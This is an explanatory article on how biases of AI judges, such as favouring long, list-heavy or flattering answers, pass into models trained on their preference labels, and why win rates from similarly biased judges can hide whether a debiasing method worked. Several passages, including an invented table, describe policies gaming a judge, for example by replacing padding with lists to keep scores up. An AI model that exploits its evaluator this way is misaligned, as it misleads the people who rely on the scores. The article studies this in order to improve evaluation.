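# Testing whether a model has lost a bias it learned from an AI judge, when the test is also run by AI judges

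## How a judge's bias enters a trained model, and where it can be corrected

An AI judge is a language model, or a scoring model built from one, that rates an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use AI judges to produce many of the preference labels that teach a new model what a good answer looks like, and many of the scores that compare the finished model with others. Humans did both jobs first and still do part of them, but they are slow and expensive. AI judges have known weaknesses, the best documented of which is a bias toward long answers, and a model trained on a judge's labels tends to learn the same weakness. Researchers have proposed many methods for removing it. However, they usually test whether a method worked by using another AI judge, which may have the same weakness.

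### From a preference label to a trained policy

A chat model begins as a program that continues text. Developers fine-tune it on example answers and then train it on preferences, which is the stage that matters here. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action, which for a language model is the next piece of text.

A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a judge preferred. The pipeline stores the prompt, the winner and the loser. Judges can also score one answer at a time. *FairJudge* (2026) calls this setting pointwise and the comparison of two answers pairwise.

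There are two common ways to train a policy on such labels. The older one first fits a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. The fitting assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then has the policy write fresh answers, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model is itself an AI judge, and whatever leaning the labels had, it can learn.

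Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. In the form that Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, give, the policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns the stored winner $y_w$ this probability of beating the loser $y_l$:

$$p_\theta(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

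Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to it. Training raises this probability across the whole set of labels, so the policy becomes more likely to write answers like the winners and less likely to write ones like the losers.

Suppose a large policy writes two answers to the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One names three benefits in 60 words. The other names the same three in 180 words, with a preamble and a recap, and is no more useful to the reader. A small judge picks the longer answer, and the pipeline stores it as the winner without recording a reason. One such label barely changes the policy, but thousands of labels, on topics such as recipes, tax forms and Python errors, also favor the longer answer. The policy can fit these labels partly by writing more, so training makes its answers longer.

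*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a real pipeline in which the judge, a GPT model from OpenAI and not a small one, tended to prefer longer responses. In a fifth of the pairs it judged, the winner was longer than the loser by 538 tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one). Models trained on such data often learn to write much longer answers as well as better ones. For some other pairs, the developers used no judge. They took the winner from a large model and the loser from a tiny one, assuming that the large model answers better. The winners in those pairs tended to be longer too, because larger models write more, so a trained model's wordiness did not necessarily come from a judge.

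Bias can also grow over repeated rounds of training. In many pipelines, the current policy writes answers, a judge labels them, and the newly trained policy writes the answers for the next round. Kim and colleagues argue that when a policy already favours some feature, more of its answers contain that feature, the judge approves of it, and training strengthens the tendency each round. One of their baselines resembles the small-judge case, with a separate ranking model, PairRM, labelling answers for a policy of seven billion parameters.

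### Which features count as artifacts

An artifact is a feature of answers that a judge rewards beyond its worth to the reader. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, study five and illustrate them with answers to the exercise question. Suppose the plain answer is "Exercise strengthens the heart and bones and lifts mood." Versions with each artifact might run:

| Artifact | Example |
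|---|---|
| Length | "Engaging in consistent physical activity, such as jogging or cycling, may over time help many individuals towards a stronger heart." |
| Lists and bold text | "Benefits: 1) **Heart** 2) **Bones** 3) **Mood**" |
| Jargon | "Physical activity promotes haemodynamic homeostasis." |
| Flattery | "What an insightful question, and how right you are to ask it!" |
| Vagueness | "Exercise supports health and well-being in many ways." |

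These are not the only biases. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) sorted the failures of several judges into six types, including "concreteness bias", in which a judge gives too much credit for citations, numbers and technical terms, whether or not they are correct. Oddly, a judge can apparently be too easy on vague answers that commit to nothing and also too impressed by answers that look precise.

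The words "beyond its worth to the reader" in the definition make artifacts hard to identify, because readers often do want a list or a longer explanation. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4, choosing between answers that one model had written to the same prompt, generally took the longer one, and almost always did when the gap in word count was large. The paper notes that this alone does not establish a bias, since the longer answers may have been better. A policy can therefore grow wordier both because longer answers are sometimes better and because the judge overvalues length. Only the increase due to the judge's overvaluing is an inherited artifact, meaning one that the policy shows because the judge that labelled its data rewarded it.

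### Why a bias is worse than random error

All sets of labels contain mistakes, but training can tolerate a fair number of them if they are random, because random errors partly average out. If a judge gets one label in five wrong at random, the longer of two equally good answers still wins about half the time, so the labels don't train the policy to write longer answers. Chance will leave some imbalance, but over 10,000 such pairs the longer answer's share of wins will usually be within one percentage point of 50%. When one answer is better, it wins 80% of the time instead of always, which weakens the training signal without changing its direction. Random errors can still do harm, particularly when there are few labels, because the policy can fit the errors themselves.

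A judge might instead pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. More labels would not remove this bias, since they would only give a more precise estimate of the 60%. The trained policy can also favor the longer answer much more strongly than the judge does. To match the labels, the DPO probability for the longer answer must be 0.6, so $\beta$ times the bracket must equal $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses $\beta = 0.1$. At that setting, the bracket is about 4.1, and the odds of the long answer over the short one rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or roughly 58. A starting model that wrote the two equally often would end up writing the long one 98 times in 100.

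That end point assumes a perfect fit and only two possible answers. Real training usually stops well short of it, often after a single pass through the data. But optimization still pushes in that direction, and it can turn a mild preference in the labels into a nearly fixed habit in the policy.

Some evidence suggests that bias is amplified one step earlier, when reward models are trained on labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 answer pairs from the training data of four reward models. Where only one answer contained jargon, human annotators had chosen it just 54.4% of the time. The reward models trained on this data favoured added jargon much more often than human readers did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models magnify small imbalances in the labels. That seems plausible, but the evidence is correlational, and a reward model may have acquired some of this preference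 in earlier training. Park and colleagues assume that judges get their biases from pre-training and instruction-tuning data.

### Correcting the labels or correcting the objective

A debiasing method, meaning any change intended to remove an inherited artifact, can act on the labels or on the quantity that training maximizes.

The simplest way to correct the labels is to discard some of the pairs. Olmo 3's developers kept only chat pairs in which the winner and the loser differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote much shorter answers. It scored lower on mathematics benchmarks, where long working helps, but the developers kept it because they almost uniformly preferred its answers when they read them informally. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the length-controlled version also performed better. This kind of filter removes the pairs in which length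 could matter most, but it doesn't change the judge's verdicts on the pairs that remain. If the judge still favours an answer that is 80 tokens longer, the labels will still teach the model that preference, though less noticeably.

Another option is to add counterexamples. Bharadwaj and colleagues start from pairs in which neither answer shows the artifact, have GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it, and add the new pair to the training data with the original winner still preferred. If the artifact is jargon, for example, the reward model is then trained on many pairs in which the answer with jargon loses. Existing pairs can also be relabeled. Zhao and colleagues take 8,000 of them, score both answers with a corrected reward model, and label the higher-scoring answer as the winner.

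Relabelling needs a better judge, and several groups have tried to build one. Park and colleagues made 8,504 pairs of answers for training judges. In each pair, the bad answer contains a serious error but is written in a style that judges score highly. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for a similar purpose, rewarding the judge for correct verdicts on pairs with a deliberately added artifact. Both methods change only the judge, so a policy already trained on the old labels stays the same until someone labels new data and trains it again.

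Corrections to the objective leave the labels as they are. The plainest is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \text{length}(y)$$

Suppose a 150-token answer earns a reward of 2.0 and a 400-token answer earns 2.3. With a per-token penalty of $\lambda = 0.002$, the scores become 1.7 and 1.5, so the short answer ranks higher. The penalty depends only on length, so an answer to a legal question that needs 400 tokens loses the same 0.8. Zhao and colleagues describe a different method, ODIN, which gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, to separate the two assessments. Other methods add a length term directly to the DPO objective.

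Zhao and colleagues object that the penalty and ODIN both assume a straight-line relation between length and reward. In the reward models they examined, reward climbed steeply with length among short answers, flattened among longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly among the longest, a pattern that a single slope cannot fit. Their method trains a small separate model to predict reward from length alone, then retrains the reward model so that its scores correlate as little as possible with that prediction while it still ranks the labelled pairs correctly. Their labels came from people, but the mechanism would apply equally to labels from an AI judge.

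With either approach, somebody has to decide how much of the judge's preference is bias, and the judge's labels may not be enough to tell. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) models each judge label as a human preference plus a deviation peculiar to the judge, and uses some trusted human labels to separate the two. According to the paper, changing the human preference or the deviation would affect the label probabilities in nearly the same way on some pairs, so the judge's labels on those pairs cannot show whether people like long answers or only the judge does.

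### Win rates and the three roles of a judge

Developers mostly report the result as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference model's. If the judge prefers the policy's answer on 520 of 800 prompts, the win rate is 65%. That figure depends on both the judge and the reference model. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, use GPT-4 as the judge and compare each trained policy with the model it started from.

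A project can use a judge in three roles. A labelling judge supplies the preferences that the policy trains on. A judge can also help developers choose the highest-scoring of the many versions of the policy saved during training. An evaluation judge produces the score reported in the paper.

The judge's middle role, choosing among versions of a policy, is easy to overlook. Suppose ten versions are equally useful but differ in how much they write. If the judge favors length, the version with the highest win rate will tend to be a wordy one, even if none of the training labels were biased.

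*Olmo 3* uses judges in all three roles. A GPT model labelled preference pairs. In the later reinforcement learning stage, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba scored open-ended chat answers directly, and those scores were the reward. The developers chose between saved versions partly by their results on a set of benchmarks that includes AlpacaEval, a test built on win rates. The published results also include AlpacaEval, in a version that adjusts for answer length. On this version, the seven-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 21.8 before preference training, 43.3 after it, and 40.9 at the end of training.

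AlpacaEval was only one of many benchmarks, most of which check answers against a known solution or run the code. The developers also looked at answer length and read samples before choosing. A project that reports little besides a win rate has much less evidence to offset the judge's preferences. Even in *Olmo 3*, labelling and evaluation are not fully separate, because the usual judge on AlpacaEval is a GPT-4 model, from the same company as the judge that labelled the preference pairs.

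## Why a win rate from a judge with the same bias is ambiguous

If a judge shares the bias that a debiasing method is meant to remove, the win rate it gives can fall when the method succeeds and hold steady when it fails. Six papers from 2024 and 2025 illustrate how researchers score their debiasing methods. They are a sample rather than a survey, so they give little evidence of how common each practice is.

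### How six papers scored their corrections

The two earliest papers deal with length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add a term to the DPO objective that grows with the difference in length between winner and loser. Training then gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won and less to pairs in which the longer one did. Later papers call this method R-DPO. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, discard the length output of their two-output reward model before reinforcement learning, so that only the quality output trains the policy.

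In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) break more than ten variants of DPO into components and combine those that scored best. One of these is length normalization, which divides an answer's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. Kim and colleagues try to stop a policy from drifting toward a few favored features over repeated rounds. They have GPT-4o infer which features decided each label, then use system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) to keep the mix of features steady.

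Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a small classifier to tell, from a reward model's internal state, which of two answers is longer, more flattering or more heavily formatted. They then train the reward model to give that classifier as little information as possible. Zhao, Cai and colleagues fit a curve to the relation between length and reward.

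| Paper | Source of the labels | What the method corrects | Judge of the result | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park, Rafailov and colleagues | People | Length, in the DPO objective | GPT-4 | Comparison of policies with similar average length |
| Chen and colleagues | People | Length, in the reward model | Mainly a language model | Scores plotted against answer length |
| *RainbowPO* | ArmoRM, a reward model | Length, in the DPO objective, among other changes | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B as a second judge |
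| Kim and colleagues | UltraFeedback, then the policy itself | Drift in five groups of features, through system prompts | GPT-4 | Agreement with human-labelled pairs |
| Zhao, Cai and colleagues | People, then a corrected reward model | Length, in the reward model | GPT-4 | A benchmark of instruction following |
| Li and colleagues | A public set of 80,000 pairs, labeller not stated | Length, flattery and formatting, in the reward model | Qwen3-235B | Nine accuracy benchmarks and a paired formatting test |

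None of the four later papers reports, in its main text, having people compare the corrected policy's answers with the uncorrected policy's. Chen and colleagues wanted an evaluation method that needed no human evaluators. Kim and colleagues use human labels, but only to check which of two supplied answers the policy's probabilities favor. Agreement with those labels on harmlessness rose from 47% to 73% under their method, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether readers would like what the policy writes. Their measure of drift is also circular, because GPT-4o defined the features in the training data, wrote the system prompts and then classified the features of the finished policy's answers.

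An unrelated second judge is also rare here. *RainbowPO* comes closest, since its judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, come from different companies, but its policy is also a Llama 3 model. Li and colleagues used a judge from Alibaba, where most of them worked, though the policies they trained were Llama models.

In most of these papers, the model that scored the policy did not write the policy's training labels. Kim and colleagues may be a partial exception. They describe UltraFeedback as human preference data, but the title of the paper behind that dataset, as Li and colleagues cite it, refers to "scaled AI feedback". Even so, two judges can share a bias without being the same model. The human labels that Park, Rafailov and colleagues used slightly favor longer answers. In the dialogue data, winners average 79.6 tokens and losers 75.7. Ordinary DPO on these labels produced answers about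 twice as long, which were then scored by GPT-4, which also favors length. More generally, Chen and colleagues point out that a policy can learn to exploit biases shared by the reward model and the evaluator. A score can also rise because the judge is related to the model that produced the training data (preference leakage), but the argument below does not depend on that.

### Separating quality from undue weight

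Take a policy's answer and a reference model's answer to the same prompt. Let $m$ be the judge's log-odds for the policy's answer, meaning the logarithm of the chance that the judge picks it divided by the chance that it doesn't. An $m$ of 0 corresponds to a 50% win rate, and an $m$ of 1.1 to about 75%. A simple model splits this quantity into two parts:

$$m = q + \sum_k b_k a_k$$

Here $q$ is the difference in quality, measured as the log-odds that a judge with no bias would give. The term $a_k$ is how much more of feature $k$ the policy's answer has than the reference answer, and $b_k$ is the undue weight the judge puts on that feature. Any real benefit the feature brings the reader is part of $q$.

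A correction to the policy then changes the judge's log-odds by

$$\Delta m = \Delta q + \sum_k b_k\,\Delta a_k$$

Win rates before and after the correction give an estimate of $\Delta m$. The developers want to know $\Delta q$ and whether the artifact has gone. They can measure some of the $\Delta a_k$, for example by counting tokens or bullet points, but they don't know the weights $b_k$ unless someone has tested the judge. For a feature that nobody has thought of, they know neither the change nor the weight.

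Park, Rafailov and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens per answer. Even such a strong relation between length and win rate does not separate $b_k$ from $q$, because the longer answers may also be better.

Real judges are more complicated than this simple model of a judge. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that reward does not rise linearly with length, so a single weight per feature is an approximation. A reported win rate also averages over prompts on which $m$ may differ a lot, and a judge may react to a list differently in a long answer than in a short one. These complications make $\Delta q$ harder to recover from a win rate, so the simple model, if anything, understates the difficulty.

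### Three policies with the same quality

The numbers in this example are invented. A judge puts an undue weight of 0.8 on length and 0.6 on lists. A policy is slightly better than the reference model, with a quality difference of $q = 0.2$, and it writes longer answers with a few more lists. Two different corrections each remove the extra length. The first changes nothing else. With the second, the policy also learns to exploit the judge's bias toward lists and starts turning everything into lists. The quality difference stays at 0.2 throughout.

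| Policy | Length difference | List difference | Judge's log-odds | Win rate, biased judge | Win rate, unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.12 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Length removed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 57.9% | 55.0% |
| Length replaced by lists | 0 | 1.5 | 1.10 | 75.0% | 55.0% |

When the policy drops its extra length, its win rate falls by 17.5 points, even though its answers are no worse for the reader. It has only lost credit that it should never have had, but on a leaderboard the drop looks like serious damage. To keep its old score without the extra length, the policy would need a very large real improvement, to a $q$ of 1.0, which an unbiased judge would score at 73.1%.

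The correction that shifted the artifact barely lowers the win rate. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the standard error on a win rate near 75% is about 1.5 points, which is too large to distinguish 75.0% from 75.4%. The developers could accurately report that answers had become much shorter while the win rate had stayed about the same, and most readers would take that as a success.

A low score is no easier to interpret. If a method left the extra length in place and damaged the answers, so that $q$ fell from 0.2 to −0.6, the policy would also score 57.9%. An unbiased judge would give it 35.4%. Counting tokens would distinguish this policy from the one whose extra length had been removed, but nobody can count a feature that hasn't been identified.

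Choosing between methods by win rate therefore favors those that shift the artifact, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a team tries many methods and settings whose quality and bias terms are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for quality and 0.3 for bias. On average, quality then accounts for only $0.1^2/(0.1^2+0.3^2)$, or 10%, of the top scorer's lead over the average candidate, and the judge's bias accounts for the rest. Trying more candidates increases the lead without increasing quality's share of it.

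*RainbowPO* shows how directly a judge can influence this kind of choice. Zhao, Winata and colleagues added six components to DPO one at a time and compared length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which use regression to adjust for answer length. The two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, disagreed on whether four of the six components raised or lowered the score. One component, which changes the reference model that DPO measures against, lowered the score by 1.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo and raised it by 2.9 with Llama 3 70B. Some of the smaller disagreements may be noise, since the standard error on the GPT-4 Turbo scores was around 0.8 points. The team averaged over judges when comparing components, which helps. They also tuned settings on the benchmark and reported their main result on it, a length-controlled win rate of 51.7% for a model that started at 22.9%. These figures do not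 show that a shifted artifact produced the gain, and a rise that large probably includes some real improvement, but a different judge could have led the team to choose different components.

In the same paper, adding length normalization to DPO cut the average answer length from 2,169 to 1,942 on the benchmark's measure, but the unadjusted GPT-4 Turbo win rate barely changed, from 42.3% to 42.4%. If that judge overvalues length, the shorter answers should have lowered the win rate, so something else must have offset that effect. The win rate alone doesn't show whether it was better content or more of some other feature the judge rewards.

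### When the circle does no harm

A biased judge still gives a fair estimate of $\Delta q$ when the bias terms sum to roughly zero. The simplest case is a change to the policy that doesn't affect the features the bias depends on. For example, if developers fix factual errors but the answers keep the same length, layout and tone, a judge biased toward long answers gives both versions the same undeserved credit, which cancels when we compare their scores against the same reference.

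A debiasing method cannot normally meet this condition, because it is meant to change the feature. Researchers can get closer by comparing policies that write equally long answers. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings, plotted score against average length, and asked which method reached the highest score at each length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues found that some of their length-corrected policies matched ordinary DPO policies in average length and beat them by close to 20% in win rate on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Length can explain little of those gains. However, those corrected policies trained under a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, so they moved further from it, which gave every other feature more room to change.

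The circle is also harmless if the judge puts no undue weight on the features that moved, regardless of who built the judge or what it labelled. A judge's general reputation is a poor substitute for measuring that weight. Li and colleagues measured it in reward models by comparing an answer in bold, or as a list, with the same answer without the formatting. An ordinary reward model favored the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list 92.5% of the time. After their correction, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%. The same test on an evaluation judge would estimate $b_k$ for bold text and lists.

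Finally, the gain may be too large for bias to explain. If the bias terms cannot add more than some amount $B$, then

$$\Delta q \geq \Delta m - B$$

Suppose a policy's win rate rises from 50% to 75%, which is a $\Delta m$ of 1.1, and we have good reason to think that bias could account for at most $B = 0.8$ of it. Then at least 0.3 of the rise is quality, enough to take an unbiased judge from 50% to about 57%. But justifying $B$ is difficult. In the formatting experiment by Li and colleagues, the ordinary reward model was trained on a dataset in which only about 2% of the pairs were wrongly labelled ones that they had added. If we read its 89.0% as a probability, the bold formatting alone was worth 2.1 in log-odds. A large general-purpose judge may be far less susceptible, and newer judges may be better than the ones in these papers, but assuming a small $B$ without testing would be rash.

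The direction of the bias sometimes resolves the ambiguity. If a judge overvalues length and the corrected policy writes shorter answers, the bias counts against that policy, so a rise in its win rate is stronger evidence of improvement than it looks. Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained one policy on labels from an ordinary reward model and another on labels from their corrected one, starting from the same Qwen model. The corrected labels cut the average answer from 254 tokens to 174, and the unadjusted win rate with GPT-4 as judge rose from 61.7% to 67.3%, which a preference for longer answers cannot explain.

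The rise in win rate could still come from another feature, such as lists. It amounts to about 0.24 in log-odds. With the invented list weight of 0.6, an increase of 0.41 in the use of lists would produce it, before allowing for whatever the policy lost by writing less. The score on an instruction-following benchmark also rose slightly, from 17.4% to 19.0%, which modestly supports the idea that some of the improvement was real. I would trust a rise in win rate alongside shorter answers more than one alongside longer answers, but it is evidence only about length.

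### Why average agreement with people does not settle the matter

Zhao, Winata and colleagues quote rates of agreement with people on AlpacaEval 2 of 68.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 67.5% for Llama 3 70B. Both are lower than the rate of about 80% that defenders of AI judges often cite for a strong judge.

Suppose people prefer the policy's answer on 500 of 1,000 prompts and the reference answer on the other 500, and the judge disagrees with them on 200. If half of these errors favor each side, the judge's win rate for the policy is 50%, which is correct. If all 200 favor the policy because it writes more, the win rate is 70%. In general, the judge's win rate can differ from the human one by as much as its rate of disagreement. Here, that 20-point difference is larger than the drop in win rate from the real correction in the example above, and several times the gain that Zhao, Cai and colleagues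 report.

The average also depends on which pairs went into it. In most collections of answer pairs, many pairs contain one answer that is plainly better, and a judge can get those right regardless of any bias about bullet points. Suppose 90% of pairs are of this kind and the judge agrees with people on 85% of them. In the other 10%, the answers differ mainly in the artifact, and the judge agrees with people only 35% of the time. Its overall agreement is then 80%. Suppose the same judge then compares a policy before and after debiasing. Both versions came from the same starting model and have similar knowledge, so a large share of the pairs will differ mainly in the artifact, and the judge does worse than chance on such pairs.

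Something like this shows up in real data. Zhao, Cai and colleagues tested reward models against human labels and reported separate results for pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer and pairs in which they had chosen the shorter one. These are the results for the models built on Gemma, an open model from Google:

| Reward model | Agreement on all pairs | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
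|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Corrected for length | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The two models' overall agreement with people's choices differs by less than a point. But the ordinary model was wrong more often than right on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, while the corrected model did almost equally well on those pairs and on pairs where people had preferred the longer one. With reward models built on Qwen, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 24 points to 8 after the correction, while overall agreement fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. People had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would have matched their choices that often. The human labels may contain some length bias too, which would make the ordinary models look better than they are.

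Agreement about whole systems can hide even more disagreement about individual labels. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on using language models to evaluate search engines, cites a study of conversational systems in which automatic measures ranked the systems exactly as people did. But their agreement with people on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

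A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on the systems being judged, and it can drop once developers start building systems around the judge. Dietz and colleagues tested this by taking entries to a 2024 search evaluation and re-sorting their results by the ratings of a language-model evaluator called Umbrela. Human assessors scored the re-sorted results higher than the originals, so Umbrela's ratings were useful. But Umbrela now gave twelve systems more than 0.95 out of 1, while the human labels put them between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original entries. Search results are not chat answers, and sorting by an evaluator's ratings exploits it more directly than training on preference labels does. Still, agreement fell because the systems had changed, while the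 evaluator stayed the same. A judge's record on older policies may likewise overstate how well it agrees with people about a policy trained or selected to score well with a similar judge.

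## How much scores rise when the judge is related to the training data

An evaluation judge can share a policy's bias even if the two are unrelated. Often, though, the judge is the same model that supplied the policy's training data, or a close relative of it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this connection affects scores. They trained "student" models on answers written by a larger model, the data generator. Preference leakage is the extra credit a student gets from a judge related to its generator, compared with the score from an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality.

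The generator and the judge are most closely related when they are the same model. They are also related when one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, which Li, Sun and colleagues call inheritance. Two models can also belong to the same family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and share much of their design and pre-training data. Outsiders often can't tell which relation holds, because most developers don't disclose what they trained on.

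In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, which gave three students per base model. They chose base models without instruction tuning so that the students would not already have learned from another chat model. The same three models that wrote the training answers then judged the students by comparing their answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

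### The leakage score

Let $WR(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student trained on model $i$'s answers, when it competes against the student trained on model $j$'s answers. The preference leakage score compares the win rate each student gets from its own generator with the average it gets from the two judges:

$$PLS(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{WR(i,i) - AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j) - AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right]$$

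$$AVG(i,j) = \frac{WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)}{2}$$

Suppose judge A gives its own student 70% of the wins against student B, while judge B gives each student 50%. Student A's average win rate is 60%, and judge A's 70% is 16.7% higher than that (10/60). Student B's average is 40%, from 30% and 50%, and judge B's 50% is 25% higher than that (10/40). The score is the mean of 16.7% and 25%, about 20.8%.

If there are no ties, the formula reduces to $d / (4\bar{w}(1-\bar{w}))$, where $d$ is the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student and $\bar{w}$ is the average of those two rates. When the students are evenly matched, the score equals the gap, so a score of 20% means the judges are about 20 points apart. For example, on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The judges disagreed about which student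 was better, and the score was 18.4%.

The score needs no human labels, which makes it cheap but limits what it can detect. In the simple model of a judge used earlier, where $b_k$ is the undue weight on feature $k$, subtracting one judge's log-odds from the other's gives

$$\sum_k (b_{k,i} - b_{k,j})\,a_k$$

The leakage score cancels out differences in the students' quality, but it also cancels out any bias the judges share. If both judges overweight length equally, that bias adds nothing to the score, no matter how much the students write. The score also doesn't show which of two disagreeing judges is wrong, because the average of their judgments isn't necessarily correct.

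### Results for students trained on the judge's answers

Li, Sun and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth model. These are the leakage scores, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
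| Gemini and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Every pair that includes Gemini has a clearly positive score, while Llama scores near zero with every partner except Gemini. Three human annotators also compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favored its own students most relative to the annotators' majority verdicts, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This small check is the only human ground truth in the main experiment. It suggests that GPT-4o favors its own students, so the near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama may partly reflect shared preferences.

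Leakage grew with the proportion of the generator's text in the training data, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared. It was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on programming and writing. The smallest students usually showed slightly more leakage, perhaps because small models learn repeated surface features more easily than anything else. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, but changed the AlpacaEval scores by less than three points. Differences of a few points between leakage scores therefore mean little. The judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

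The next comparison varied the relation between generator and judge. It used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

For the inheritance rows, Mistral models that had been trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers wrote the training data for a new pair of students. The leakage was almost as large after this extra step. GPT-4o as a judge can therefore inflate a student's scores even if it wrote none of the student's training data, as long as the model that did write it was trained on GPT-4o's answers.

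In the same-series row, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the older-series row, the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li, Sun and colleagues think the older models favor the related students less because their architecture and training data differ more. But older judges are also weaker, and a judge that decides partly at random gives win rates closer to 50%, which shrinks the measured gap. The 2.8% is therefore a poor reason to treat an older model from the same family as independent.

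Public leaderboards also provide some evidence. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Such a small shift for three models, on a list of around 40, could have many causes, so the controlled experiments are much better evidence.

### Results for students trained on the judge's labels

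The students in those experiments imitated their generators' writing, whereas a policy trained on preference labels learns only which answers the judge picked. To test this case, the researchers first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on answers written by people. GPT-4o and Gemini then each labelled pairs of answers, and DPO on each set of labels produced a separate student. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning on the judges' own answers. When the researchers put four of a generator's answers in a student's prompt as examples, instead of training on them, the score was −2.7%.

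Li, Sun and colleagues link the lower DPO figure to earlier findings that training on pairs leads to less memorization. A simpler explanation may be that labels pass on much less of a judge's preferences, since a label conveys at most one bit while a written answer contains hundreds of tokens of its author's style. The judges were also instructed to ignore length when labelling, which may have weakened one possible route for their preferences to reach the model.

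For evenly matched students, a score of 5.2% means each judge's win rate is about 2.6 points from the average of the two, which is still nearly half the 5.6-point gain Zhao, Cai and colleagues reported for their length correction. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from one pair of judges and one base model. The DPO scores were 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, and changing only the judges' instructions has moved scores by similar amounts. The true effect could be close to zero or well above 5%.

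The low DPO score suggests that a judge's labels only weakly transmit the preferences specific to that judge. It provides almost no information about the biases that judges share, which debiasing methods often target. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini both overvalue length, and each trains a policy that writes longer answers. If the two policies write equally long answers, length adds nothing to the leakage score, but both judges may still favor either policy over an equally good model that writes less.

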